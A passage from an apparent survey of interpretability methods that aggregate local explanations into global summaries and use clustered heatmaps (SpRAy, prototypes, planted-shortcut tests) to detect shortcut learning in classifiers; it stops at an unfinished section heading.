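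The function to learn has four features:

y = 0.02 · x1 · x2 + x3 · x4

Nearly every input is the point (1, 1, 0, 0). With probability 1 in 100,000, the input is instead a random combination in which each feature is 0, 1 or 2. The network has one hidden layer whose units square their inputs, and training includes *weight decay*, a penalty on the squared size of the weights.

The gradient of the function is (0.02 · x2, 0.02 · x1, x4, x3). At the common point this is (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0), so the output there is sensitive only to x1 and x2. Averaged over the population, the mean squared slope is about 0.0004 for x1 and 0.000017 for x3, so x1 and x2 dominate the gradient outer product matrix. But the network must also fit the rare inputs, and the coefficient of x3 · x4 is 50 times that of x1 · x2. The most efficient way to represent the function therefore puts most of the weight on x3 and x4.

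In the trained network, the cosine similarity between WᵀW and the gradient outer product matrix was below 0.068, where 1 would mean that they were proportional. Boix-Adsera and colleagues prove that suitable choices of the population and the penalty make the similarity arbitrarily close to zero, even if the gradient matrix is raised to a power.

Both matrices are accurate here. The gradients describe how the output responds at the inputs the network usually receives, and the weights reflect the function it computes over all the inputs it has to handle. An auditor who collected gradients at 1,000 random inputs would have only about a 1% chance of including a rare input, and would probably report that x3 and x4 had no effect. The first-layer weights would reveal the larger term. Comparing the two matrices adds little when the ansatz holds, but a large disagreement could warn the auditor that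 the network has capacities that the sampled inputs do not trigger.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues propose a replacement that follows from the conditions for training to have finished. Consider a layer with weights W, and let hᵢ be its input for training example i. At convergence, the average parameter gradient for this layer and the pull of the weight decay cancel out:

(1/n) · Σᵢ (∂ℓᵢ/∂(Whᵢ)) · hᵢᵀ + λW = 0

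Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the weight decay. Multiplying on the left by Wᵀ turns the derivative with respect to the layer's output into ∇ℓᵢ, the derivative with respect to its input. Rearranging gives the theorem:

WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) · Σᵢ ∇ℓᵢ · hᵢᵀ

In the counterexample, the similarity between the two sides was 0.994. The right-hand side multiplies each gradient by the input where it was taken, while the gradient outer product matrix multiplies each gradient by itself. But these gradients are of the loss, not the output, so they combine the slope of the function with the size of the remaining error.

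The two formulas usually agree in practice. For a family of kernel machines, Boix-Adsera and colleagues show that both can be written as sums over pairs of training examples, differing only in how they measure each pair's similarity. In modular addition, the two measures were almost proportional. With their formula, the recursive feature machine averaged 85.2% accuracy on 120 tabular tasks, compared with 85.1% for the original. Both versions also learned modular addition perfectly, but they arrived at different striped matrices from the same training examples. The differences between the matrices' entries do not affect the models' answers.

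The theorem holds exactly only after training has converged with some weight decay. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, the two sides of its equation were weakly correlated for most of training and matched only near the end. Computing the right-hand side also requires the training examples and their labels, which an outside auditor may not have. Computing the gradient outer product matrix requires only the model and a set of inputs.

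## Summaries built from many local explanations, and how well they imitate the model

The gradient outer product matrix summarizes many local explanations, but interpreting it takes some linear algebra. Most software offers simpler summaries, which start from a table W with one row per input and one column per feature. The entry Wᵢⱼ is the slope or attribution of feature j at input i.

How one reduces the table can decide what one finds. Suppose an insurer's model gives each driver a risk score

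f = 2 · |a| + m

where a is the driver's age minus 50, in decades, and m is the distance driven per year, in tens of thousands of kilometres. For four drivers, the scores and slopes are:

| Driver | Age | m | Score | Slope for age | Slope for distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 1 |
| B | 40 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| C | 60 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 70 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

The average slope is 0 for age and 1 for distance, so age looks irrelevant, although it accounts for 80% of the variance in these scores. Averaging the absolute slopes gives 2 and 1, which correctly ranks age first but no longer shows that getting older lowers the score for half the drivers and raises it for the other half. Splitting the drivers at age 50 and averaging the slopes within each group gives (−2, 1) and (2, 1), which shows both the size and the direction of the effect.

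### Averaging attributions

The usual summary is the mean absolute attribution. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2022) calls it a "makeshift" global measure because it comes from methods that were not designed to give a global view.

Exact SHAP values generally take a lot of computation, because the number of feature subsets to consider doubles with each added feature. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) introduced TreeExplainer, an algorithm that computes exact values in polynomial time for models built from decision trees by using the structure of the trees. This makes it practical to explain every row of a dataset, and the paper argues that the combined explanations represent global structure while each remains faithful to the model. That claim applies to the full set of explanations, and averaging each feature's values across rows discards most of the information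 in that set.

For the four drivers, the version of SHAP that ignores dependence between features gives age an attribution of 2 · |a| − 3, where 3 is the average of 2 · |a|. The attributions are 1, −1, −1 and 1. Grouping by SHAP value would put the drivers aged 30 and 70 together even though their slopes are opposite, as with x1 · x2. With more drivers, a plot of the attributions against age would form a V, which would still show that the slope reverses at 50.

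Text raises a further problem, because most words are missing from most documents. LIME's measure of a word's global importance is

Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|)

Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, point out that this formula assumes more frequent words matter more. Suppose "the" has an attribution of 0.01 in each of 10,000 reviews, and "dreadful" has 0.5 in each of 50. The sums are 100 and 25, and their square roots are 10 and 5, so the formula rates "the" as twice as important as "dreadful".

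Van der Linden and colleagues tried two alternatives. The first divides the sum of a word's absolute attributions by the number of documents in which the word has a nonzero attribution, which puts "dreadful" far ahead of "the". But it assumes that a word has a similar effect wherever it occurs, so a word that matters for only one topic gets a lower score each time it appears in documents on other topics. The second multiplies LIME's measure by a weight, which is 1 for the word whose importance is most concentrated in a single class and 0 for the word whose importance is most evenly spread across classes.

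The measures were tested on a network that classified 3,000 sentences from film, product and business reviews as positive or negative, and on a larger task with several classes of document. The test removes the words that a measure ranks highest and records how much the model's predictions change. LIME's measure did not reliably represent the model's global behaviour, and the alternatives did better. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) reports that the average did best with two classes, while *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction* (Li, Cummings and Mintz, 2020) reports that a different measure did best with more than two.

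The average has the opposite bias to the sum. A misspelling that occurs once, with an attribution of 0.6, would outrank "dreadful". Mor and colleagues propose a correction for explanations made of *anchors*. A word is an anchor in a document if the model very probably keeps its label as long as that word stays, while other words change at random. If P is a word's share of all the anchors for a class and N is its share of all the other word occurrences in that class, then its score is

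(1/α) · P − (1/α − 1) · N

where α is the assumed probability that an anchor is genuine rather than noise. With α = 0.5, this is 2P − N. A word like "the", with 2% of the anchors but 5% of the other occurrences, scores −1%. A word with 1% of the anchors and 0.1% of the rest scores 1.9%, and a word that occurs only once scores almost nothing.

Computing time is also an obstacle. Finding the anchors in 10,000 documents with the published code took Mor and colleagues almost two days. They cut this to about an hour by improving the code, and then to minutes by skipping words that had no chance of reaching the top of the list and accepting rougher estimates for the others. For a model that detects spam in reviews of toys and games, one of the ten highest-ranking words was "Christmas". This is useful to an auditor, who can then add or remove the word and see whether the label changes.

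### Picking representative cases

Instead of averaging the rows, one can select a few to read. Ribeiro and colleagues call their method submodular pick. It looks for a set S of at most B inputs that maximises

c(S) = Σⱼ Iⱼ · [some input i in S has Wᵢⱼ > 0]

where W holds the absolute sizes of the attributions and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A set of cases therefore scores well if its explanations mention many important features between them, and repeating a feature earns nothing. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so the algorithm is greedy. It starts with no cases and repeatedly adds the one that raises c most.

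For the four drivers, the importance of age is √8 ≈ 2.8 and that of distance is √4 = 2. Every driver has nonzero slopes for both features, so any one of them reaches the maximum total of 4.8. Adding a second driver doesn't increase this total, so the algorithm ranks the pair A and C no higher than A and B. An auditor who saw only A and B would conclude that getting older lowers the score.

The finding by van der Linden and colleagues is relevant to the weights Iⱼ. If common words get too much weight, the algorithm will tend to select documents that contain them. Their experiments did not test whether the selected documents were representative. Ribeiro and colleagues had shown only that people made better choices after seeing the selected cases than after seeing random ones.

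Selection works better when each explanation includes the conditions under which it applies. Linear explanations don't include them, so readers have to guess how far each one extends. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) replaced LIME's linear explanations with conditions that are enough to keep the prediction almost unchanged, and tested them on a census dataset and a hospital readmission dataset. Explanations chosen by submodular pick covered many more cases than those chosen at random, at the same level of precision.

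*L2GTX* (Mekonnen, Longo and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to time series such as heartbeat recordings. Its local explanations consist of events, such as a rise, a fall or a peak. The same event can occur slightly earlier or later in different recordings, so L2GTX clusters similar events and treats each cluster as a feature. It then selects representative recordings and reports the average and spread of event times in each cluster. Unlike submodular pick alone, this produces a summary for each class.

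### Merging local rules

Some methods give local explanations as rules. LORE, for example, generates artificial inputs around the one it is explaining, labels them with the model and trains a small decision tree on them. The original input's path through the tree gives a rule such as "if age is at most 25, the job is clerk and income is at most 900, refuse the loan".

GLocalX, by Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021), merges such rules step by step:

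1. Treat the rules for each input as a separate explanation.
2. Find the two explanations that are most alike in the inputs they cover.
3. Merge them. Rules with the same label combine into broader ones, and where rules with different labels overlap, the algorithm narrows one of them.
4. Keep the merged version if it gives a better balance between accuracy and simplicity, and continue until no merge helps.

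Suppose a second rule refuses clerks aged at most 30 with an income of at most 800. A merged rule might refuse clerks aged at most 30 with an income of at most 900. It covers a clerk aged 30 who earns 900, although neither original rule does. Merging therefore creates claims that are in none of the local explanations and that have to be checked against the model. *Global explanations with local scoring* (Guidotti, 2020) describes an earlier method from the same group of researchers, which avoids much of this risk by scoring the local rules and extracting the most relevant ones.

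Setzu and colleagues report that GLocalX imitated several models accurately with small sets of rules, and did about as well as methods that learn global rules directly. The local rules evidently contained enough information to build a competitive global summary, but starting from them brought no clear gain in accuracy.

### Keeping a few local models

Neighbouring inputs often have similar explanations, so a local model fitted around one input may be nearly as accurate for many others. *EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) uses this redundancy to replace hundreds of local models with a handful, called proxies.

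Let g₁, …, gₘ be the local models, x₁, …, xₙ the inputs, and ℓ a measure of the error between a local model's prediction and the original model's output. One version of the problem is to find the set S of k local models that minimises

L(S) = (1/n) · Σⱼ min ℓ(gᵢ(xⱼ), f(xⱼ))

where the minimum is over the models i in S. Each input counts only the error of whichever proxy fits it best. A second version maximises *coverage*, the share of inputs for which at least one proxy has an error of at most ε. The version that Seppäläinen and colleagues recommend gives equal weight to coverage and to the relative reduction in L.

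There are about 255 billion ways to choose five models out of 500. Instead of checking them all, the greedy algorithm makes five passes, each time adding the model that improves the objective most. In all three versions, adding a model later never helps more than adding it earlier. For objectives with this property, a classic theorem guarantees that the greedy set achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible improvement.

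In practice, greedy selection came closer to the optimum. Seppäläinen and colleagues compared greedy and optimal sets of five explanations, chosen from 100 LIME explanations, on four datasets. The greedy sets covered between 78% and 86% of inputs on average, and the optimal sets between 80% and 87%. When the aim was to minimise error, the greedy sets' training error was between 1.25 and 2.1 times that of the optimal sets. On new inputs, it was at most about 1.2 times as high.

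The main experiments used twelve datasets, ranging in size from 2,059 used cars to 266,421 simulated particle collisions, and the models included neural networks, random forests and boosted trees. Seppäläinen and colleagues measured errors on inputs that were not used to make the local explanations. For each new input, they used the proxy assigned to the nearest training input. On most datasets, about five proxies matched or beat the full set of 500 local models, and adding more brought little improvement. A local model fitted around one input can be a poor fit even a short distance away. A proxy has to work for many inputs, which probably filters out the worst local models and explains how a few proxies can beat the full set.

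One dataset consisted of four clusters of points, each with its own known linear function. The proxies' coefficients closely matched the true ones, and the method assigned most new points the proxy for the right cluster. The method can therefore recover a global pattern when that pattern consists of a few linear pieces. For the particle collisions, four proxies described how a random forest distinguished sprays of particles produced by quarks from those produced by gluons. Wider sprays counted as evidence for gluons, as physical theory predicts.

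Local explanations did less well on the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict income from census records. A single linear model had a lower average error on new inputs than even the full set of local models, but its coverage, the share of inputs for which it was accurate to within the tolerance, was only about 60%, lower than that of the proxies. Average error and coverage can therefore rank the same summaries differently, so an auditor needs to know which one a paper reports.

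In the same comparison, the proxies matched or outperformed submodular pick and took seconds to find, whereas GLocalX took hundreds or thousands of seconds. With rules as the local explanations, the method performed about as well as GLocalX. However, five proxies do not amount to five rules, because the procedure ignores where the inputs lie, and the inputs assigned to one proxy may be scattered across the input space. For the four drivers, the proxies −2a + m and 2a + m reproduce every score, but one still has to notice that the dividing line is age 50.

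### Splitting the inputs into groups

Other methods look for the dividing lines directly. *GLEAMS* (2024) splits the input space into rectangular cells until a linear model is accurate in each one. A single split at age 50 would describe the insurer's model exactly. The coefficients of a cell's linear model are the local explanation for every input in that cell, and one can compute global importance measures from the cells without running the original model again.

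*Regional effect* methods split only where features interact. They usually start by drawing a curve for each input, which shows how the output changes as x1 varies over its range and the other features stay fixed. In the running example, x1 · x2, each curve is a straight line with slope x2. With standard normal inputs, the average of all the curves is flat, so x1 appears to have no effect. The method then searches for the threshold on another feature that makes the slopes within each part most similar. Splitting at x2 = 0 gives average slopes of about 0.8 and −0.8. The variance of the slopes within each part falls from 1 to 0.36, and further splits would separate steep lines from shallow ones.

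This search would not split the drivers. Varying age gives every driver the same V-shaped curve, shifted up or down by the distance driven, so one curve describes the effect of age for everybody.

*CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews several methods of this kind. VINE clusters the curves, REPID uses a decision tree to split the inputs, and GADGET extends that approach to more features at once. Some analysts choose the groups beforehand, as in *Glocal Explanations of Expected Goal Models in Soccer* (2023), which explains a model for groups of observations rather than for single ones.

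Meng and colleagues call such groups cohorts and identify a problem with averaging explanations within them. Because SHAP and LIME can depend on the model's outputs far from the input, two models that behave identically for every member of a cohort may get different explanations for it. CohEx deals with this by recomputing the explanations as the cohorts change:

1. Choose k inputs at random as centres and assign every input to the nearest one.
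2. Recompute each input's attributions using only the other members of its cohort as background.
3. Average the attributions within each cohort.
4. Add or remove centres to reduce the squared differences between the members' attributions and their cohort's average, with a penalty for having too many cohorts.
5. Return to step 2 until the result stops improving, then start again from new random centres and keep the best result.

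Their first test used a made-up medical classifier with two features, age and the share of family members with the disease. For almost every patient, LIME gave age the larger attribution. Only CohEx found a cohort in which family history mattered more, and within that region the decision boundary did depend mainly on family history.

Meng and colleagues tested whether explanations were local to their cohorts by randomly changing the model's outputs outside a cohort and measuring how much the cohort's explanation changed. For a model that predicts bicycle rentals, the change was 0.50 with CohEx and between 2.5 and 3.6 with the other methods. CohEx also had the smallest differences within cohorts on this dataset. On the MNIST digits, CohEx's lead over REPID was well within the variation between runs. Part of the improvement may come from recomputing the attributions rather than from finding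 better groups, because the methods group different numbers.

CohEx's cohorts were unstable. On a scale where 100% means two runs produced identical groups and 0% means they agreed no more than chance, CohEx scored 44% for the bicycle model and 33% for the digits, while REPID scored 100% on both. If two runs divide the same customers differently, an auditor can't treat either division as a fact about the model. REPID's perfect score doesn't show that its groups are correct, because a method can return the same poor split every time.

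### What fidelity on new data establishes

High fidelity means little unless it is measured on new inputs. For example, a different pair of proxies, 4 + m for those aged 30 and 70 and 2 + m for those aged 40 and 60, also reproduces the four drivers' scores exactly, although age has no slope in either. For a driver aged 35, the true score is 3 + m, which −2a + m gives exactly, but both flat proxies are wrong by 1.

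A summary's fidelity on new inputs is evidence of its fidelity on the population they came from. If a summary gives the same label as the model for 950 out of 1,000 random applicants, it probably agrees on 94% to 96% of all such applicants. But the disagreements could all fall within one small group, which might be the group the auditor is worried about. Fidelity should also be compared with a baseline, because if the model refuses 90% of applicants, the summary "refuse everyone" has 90% fidelity.

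Some summaries improve their fidelity by leaving inputs out. Li and colleagues apply each local model only to inputs within a fixed distance of the one it explains. They then use integer programming, an exact optimisation method for yes/no choices, to select at most K local models that together cover as many inputs as possible, each of which must reach a required fidelity. On medical tasks with several classes, this achieved 90% fidelity while covering 40% to 50% of the data, whereas existing global methods achieved 70% on all of it. At 45% coverage, the summary correctly reproduces about 41% of all the predictions and leaves the remaining 55% of inputs unexplained. It may suit a doctor who wants reliable explanations for some patients, but probably not an auditor looking for a trend across all patients.

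Mekonnen and colleagues measure the "global faithfulness" of their time-series summaries by averaging how well each local surrogate fits the classifier around its own input. This tests the surrogates, but not whether the summary's average timing of a rise or a peak would let anyone predict the classifier's output for a new recording.

Even a summary with perfect fidelity over a population may not show which features the model uses. Suppose every driver in the insurer's records got a licence at 20. A summary based on years of driving would then be as accurate as one based on age, even if only age affects the model's score. To tell the two summaries apart, the insurer would have to query the model with a driver such as a 60-year-old who passed the test last year. A fidelity test on new records from the same population would never include such a driver.

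Fidelity also doesn't show how the model arrives at its outputs. A network could compute 2 · |a| with two hidden units, as 2 · max(a, 0) + 2 · max(−a, 0), while another program could look up the age in a table. Their outputs are identical, so any summary fits both equally well. *Learning Global Transparent Models Consistent with Local Contrastive Explanations* (2020) acknowledges that a global stand-in may not fully replicate the reasoning of the model it imitates. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) raises a similar problem with attributions. In its example, a TreeExplainer diagram breaks down a predicted mortality rate of 4 into 2.5 + 0.5 + 3 − 2, one number per feature. The sum is correct, but a doctor still can't tell why each number has its value or why adding them makes medical sense.

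The difference between the network and the table doesn't matter to an insurer that wants to know how scores vary with age, but it does matter to an engineer who plans to edit the model. Removing the unit max(−a, 0) would eliminate the effect of age for everyone under 50 and leave older drivers' scores unchanged, and a summary of the outputs wouldn't reveal that the unit exists.

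## Finding hidden shortcuts by grouping explanations

An auditor who suspects a hidden shortcut only needs to notice that the model decides some group of cases in an odd way and then find out why. This doesn't require a summary that reproduces all of the model's outputs. Several researchers have therefore clustered the local explanations for a whole dataset and looked at what the members of each cluster have in common. A cluster is a global trend in the sense that the model treats the inputs in it alike. If a cluster suggests a rule, such as "this mark makes the model answer 'horse'", the auditor can test the rule on new or edited inputs.

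Clustering has exposed some habits that nobody was looking for. Experiments in which researchers planted the shortcut themselves give a less encouraging picture.

### Spectral relevance analysis

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to search for shortcuts in image classifiers. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually watching its trainer's reactions. The method has four main steps:

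1. Compute a heatmap for every image of one class, showing how much each pixel contributed to the score for that class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, such as 20 by 20 cells.
3. Cluster the heatmaps by similarity.
4. Estimate how many distinct groups there are, and look at the images and heatmaps in each.

The heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the output score and distributes it backwards through the model, layer by layer. Each unit's relevance goes to the units that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The total relevance stays the same at every layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output score.

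These scores can pick up things that gradients miss. Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied networks that had learned the video game Breakout, where a good strategy is to dig a tunnel through the side of a brick wall so that the ball bounces around above it. The relevance of the tunnel's pixels grew during training, but gradient maps never gave them any weight. Clustering gradients would have been very unlikely to reveal this strategy.

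The word "spectral" refers to the eigenvalues used in the third and fourth steps. SpRAy links each heatmap to its nearest neighbours (about log n of them for n heatmaps) and records the links in a matrix W, with 1 for a linked pair and 0 otherwise. D is a diagonal matrix with the number of links each heatmap has. The matrix

L = D − W

then has one zero eigenvalue for every group of heatmaps that has no links to the rest. Take four heatmaps, with one link between the first two and another between the last two. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros mean two groups. Real groups usually have some links between them. Adding a weak link of 0.1 between the second and third heatmaps changes the eigenvalues to about 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1, and the large jump after the second value still indicates two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues use a rescaled version of L so that they can compare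 classes of different sizes.

### Horses and aeroplanes

They applied SpRAy to two classifiers for PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs of 20 kinds of object that had served as a benchmark for years. One was a deep neural network. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patterns of light and dark across the image and applies a linear classifier to the summary. The two were almost equally good at recognising horses, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier. (Average precision is 100% when a classifier ranks every horse photograph above all the others.)

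The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's often highlighted the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag near that corner, from the same online picture collection. Researchers had already noticed this by inspecting heatmaps one at a time, but SpRAy found it again without any hint of what to look for. It divided the classifier's heatmaps into four groups, which highlighted a horse and rider, hurdles and other riding scenery, the tag in portrait photographs, and the tag in landscape photographs. The tag probably formed two groups because it lands in a different part of the shrunken heatmap in each format, so a single shortcut can produce several clusters.

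Clustering the photographs themselves grouped them by layout and colour and did not isolate the tagged ones. The network's heatmaps formed a single connected group. The tag clusters therefore depended on how the Fisher vector classifier used the photographs as well as on what was in them.

Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the finding by editing images. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, it classified the picture as "horse". Removing the tag barely changed the network's decision. Across the test photographs, the Fisher vector classifier also detected a considerably larger share of the horses when the tag was present.

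The heatmaps also helped to rule out a suspected reliance on hurdles. The network's performance on horses varied with whether a photograph contained a hurdle, but its heatmaps highlighted the jumping horse and its rider instead.

The aeroplane class is better evidence for clustering, because there it revealed a shortcut that Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they earlier inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The network accepts only square images, so they had padded the photographs by repeating their border pixels. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue sky. The eigenvalues for this class had large gaps, and one cluster consisted of photographs in which the network relied on the padding. Changing the method of padding strongly affected the network's output.

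A simple average of the heatmaps would have been enough to reveal some shortcuts. The Fisher vector classifier's average heatmap for horses was concentrated at the bottom and in the bottom left corner, and its average for boats was concentrated along the bottom because it recognised boats by the water. Averaging works here, as it does with the aligned celebrity faces, because the tag and the water stay in roughly the same place across images. Clustering is more useful when a shortcut affects only some of the images or when several patterns overlap in the average.

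### From 20 classes to 1,000

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, too many to examine the eigenvalues and clusters of each by hand, so Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) rank the classes automatically in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*. They cluster each class's heatmaps in several ways and, for each clustering, calculate how far apart the clusters are relative to the spread within them. The average of these values, τ, is high when the explanations fall into clearly separate groups.

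To check the ranking, Anders and colleagues looked by hand for likely shortcuts in 103 classes, using the image network VGG-16. These were the 20 classes with the highest τ, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. Among the top 20, τ was a good guide to which classes had a likely shortcut, so a high τ is a reason to look more closely. In the other two sets it was little better than chance, and even some of the lowest-ranked classes had likely shortcuts, so a low τ does not rule one out. They also point out that their judgements of what counted as a likely shortcut were subjective.

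The clusters included laptops rendered from the same angle on a white background, garbage trucks with the same watermark, and cartons with Chinese characters across the middle. In the class "stole" (a kind of shawl), one cluster showed stoles on mannequins, and the heatmaps highlighted the mannequins' heads.

The most clearly separated cluster isn't always the most suspicious one. Of 32 clusters for "swimming trunks", the two that contributed most to τ contained valid examples of swimming trunks. The third showed men's upper bodies, which often appear with swimming trunks but should not be enough to identify them. This class separated best when Anders and colleagues used the relevance of units in a middle layer of the network instead of the relevance of pixels. Simple marks, such as a grey border round pictures of mountain bikes, separated best using pixel relevance.

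Anders and colleagues got mixed results when they worked with 100 of the classes and added suspected shortcuts to all the validation images. Adding a pattern of puzzle pieces, which they had found in the class "jigsaw puzzle", made accuracy collapse, though such a pattern is arguably a fair clue to a jigsaw rather than a shortcut. The Chinese characters from the cartons also lowered accuracy. The garbage-truck watermark had only a slight effect, although the heatmaps had highlighted it. It may well contribute to the score for those garbage trucks without being strong enough to make the model classify other objects as garbage trucks. A cluster of heatmaps cannot show whether a feature merely contributes to a class's score or is strong enough to change the classification of other objects.

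### Typical and unusual decisions

If the same object appears in two different places, its pixel heatmaps will look different. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, avoid much of this problem by calculating the relevance of units in a hidden layer. They treat each unit as a concept, such as feathers or the colour red. For every class, they describe the relevance vectors ν of the training images with a mixture of normal distributions:

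p(ν) = λ1 · N(μ1, Σ1) + … + λm · N(μm, Σm)

Each distribution N represents one typical way the model recognises the class. Its weight λ is the share of images it accounts for, μ is the average relevance vector and Σ describes the spread around μ. Dreyer and colleagues call these typical decisions prototypes and illustrate each with the training image closest to μ.

For a new prediction, p(ν) measures how typical the decision is, and the difference ν − μ shows which concepts the prediction depends on more or less than the prototype does. Suppose a flamingo prototype has a relevance of 0.4 for red, 0.3 for feathers and 0.1 for water, and a new prediction has 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. The difference is (−0.3, 0, 0.3), so this prediction depends less on red and more on water than usual.

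Dreyer and colleagues first compared the prototypes of 20 ImageNet classes in VGG-16, using one prototype per class. The fish prototypes resembled each other, as did the bird prototypes. Brambling and robin, two birds with some orange-brown plumage, were 80% similar, and one of the main differences between them was a grey-white spotted texture. Using several prototypes per class revealed likely shortcuts. The network apparently associated some cats with the boxes or buckets they sat in, some dogs with tennis balls, and lynxes and white wolves with the fences in front of them. The prototypes also revealed errors in the dataset, such as tigers labelled "tiger cat".

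A decision can be typical of a network and still rely on a shortcut. If a network often relies on cartons to recognise cats, that strategy will have a prototype, and a new prediction that relies on a carton will count as typical. The measure of typicality can flag departures from the network's usual strategies, but someone has to look at the prototypes to find out whether those strategies are bad.

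### Shortcuts planted on purpose

We can't use case reports to measure how many shortcuts a method misses, because nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts in ImageNet. When researchers plant a shortcut themselves, they know what the method should find.

Anders and colleagues did this with the MNIST digits. For each digit in turn, they coloured 20% of its images, trained a network and ran SpRAy on the heatmaps for that digit. They then coloured all the validation images to measure how strongly the network had learned the shortcut. The heatmaps separated clearly for six of the ten digits. For five of these (0, 3, 6, 7 and 9), the network's accuracy on coloured images was below 30%, and it tended to misclassify them as the digit that had been coloured in training. The sixth, the digit 1, had a high τ even though colour caused its network comparatively few errors. The most worrying case was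 the digit 8, whose network often misclassified coloured digits as an 8 even though τ was close to zero. An auditor relying on SpRAy would have missed that shortcut.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) is the main study of planted shortcuts, and it tests single explanations instead of clusters. The researchers asked whether explanations can reveal a shortcut the user does not already suspect. They trained a small convolutional network and a larger one, ResNet-50, on three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and distinguishing ten dog breeds. The shortcut was either a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and it always appeared with one class. In the bone-age task, for example, the tag marked children before puberty.

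To check that a network had learned the shortcut, they added it to images that the network assigned to other classes. They counted a network as a shortcut model if more than 85% of these images switched to the marked class, and as a normal model if fewer than 10% did for any of the shortcuts. They then compared heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images. Values of 0.2 to 0.4 indicate weak similarity, and values above 0.75 high similarity.

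For the X-rays of hands, the results for plain gradients and for guided backpropagation, a modified gradient that keeps only positive signals, were:

| Heatmaps compared | Tag, gradient | Tag, guided | Blur, gradient | Blur, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on marked images, against the shortcut's true location | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Shortcut model against normal model, unmarked images | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
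| Shortcut model against normal model, marked images | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

A useful method would have a high value in the first row and low values in the other two. The first row shows that both kinds of heatmap locate the tag quite well in a tagged image, but neither locates the blur.

The second row represents an auditor who has only unmarked images. Guided backpropagation gives the two models similar heatmaps, so nothing would alert the auditor. The gradient maps differ more, with a value of 0.37, but two normal networks trained from different random starting points might also have rather different gradient maps. An auditor with a single model would also have nothing to compare it with. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods could reliably reveal an unknown shortcut.

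The third row concerns false alarms. A high value means that a model that ignores the shortcut has much the same heatmap as one that relies on it. For dog breeds, the gradient maps of normal models matched the tag's location better (0.76) than those of shortcut models did (0.71), so an auditor who saw them would probably flag the wrong model. Guided backpropagation was the best at locating known tags but also among the most prone to false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier findings that methods of this type hardly depend on the weights in a network's upper layers, so their heatmaps may reflect the image more than the model.

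Two other kinds of explanation had similar limits. TCAV measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user defines with example images. When Adebayo and colleagues tested for the tag, the stripes and the blur, it detected all but the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist, the results did not differ significantly between shortcut models and normal models. Influence functions rank training images by their effect on a prediction. They identified tagged training images if the test image also had a tag, so the user again has to pick the right image.

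Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, with or without explanations, whether they would recommend a model for use. No kind of explanation led participants to clearly reject the shortcut models if they had not been warned about possible shortcuts. Among those who had been warned, only those using TCAV clearly rejected these models.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It too compares explanations from models with and without the shortcut. A difference between them proves that the explanations contain information about the shortcut, but not that an auditor with only one model would know how to interpret it.

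### Newer planted tests

The planted test closest to the clustering studies used audio. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes a method that looks for concepts that recur across the explanations of many recordings. The test datasets contained five planted correlations, and the classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. For three of the four, the method produced a concept that clearly described the planted sound. For the fourth, wind, it produced only "a continuous sound". It raised no false alarms for models that had not learned a shortcut. This result is much better than Adebayo and colleagues', and the method was given no information about the shortcuts in advance, but four learned shortcuts are too few to estimate how often it would fail.

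Other recent benchmarks vary the strength of the shortcut. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses a dataset of dogs, ships and cars in which some of the dog photographs have a coloured square in the lower right corner. As the share of marked dogs rose, the network became less accurate on ships with the square and on dogs without it. The paper tests whether explanations that trace a prediction back to regions of the training images highlight the square. But the researchers apply these explanations to ships that they have marked themselves, so the test measures whether the method can locate a known shortcut.

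*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) also varies the kind of shortcut. Each image shows an item of clothing pasted onto a photograph, and the shortcut is a coloured patch, a type of background or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matches the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images, compared with 10% by chance. One test set keeps this correlation and another removes it, so a drop in accuracy from the first to the second indicates how much a model relies on the shortcut. The tint makes this a harder test for heatmaps because it has no specific location for them to highlight.

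### Why case reports and planted tests disagree

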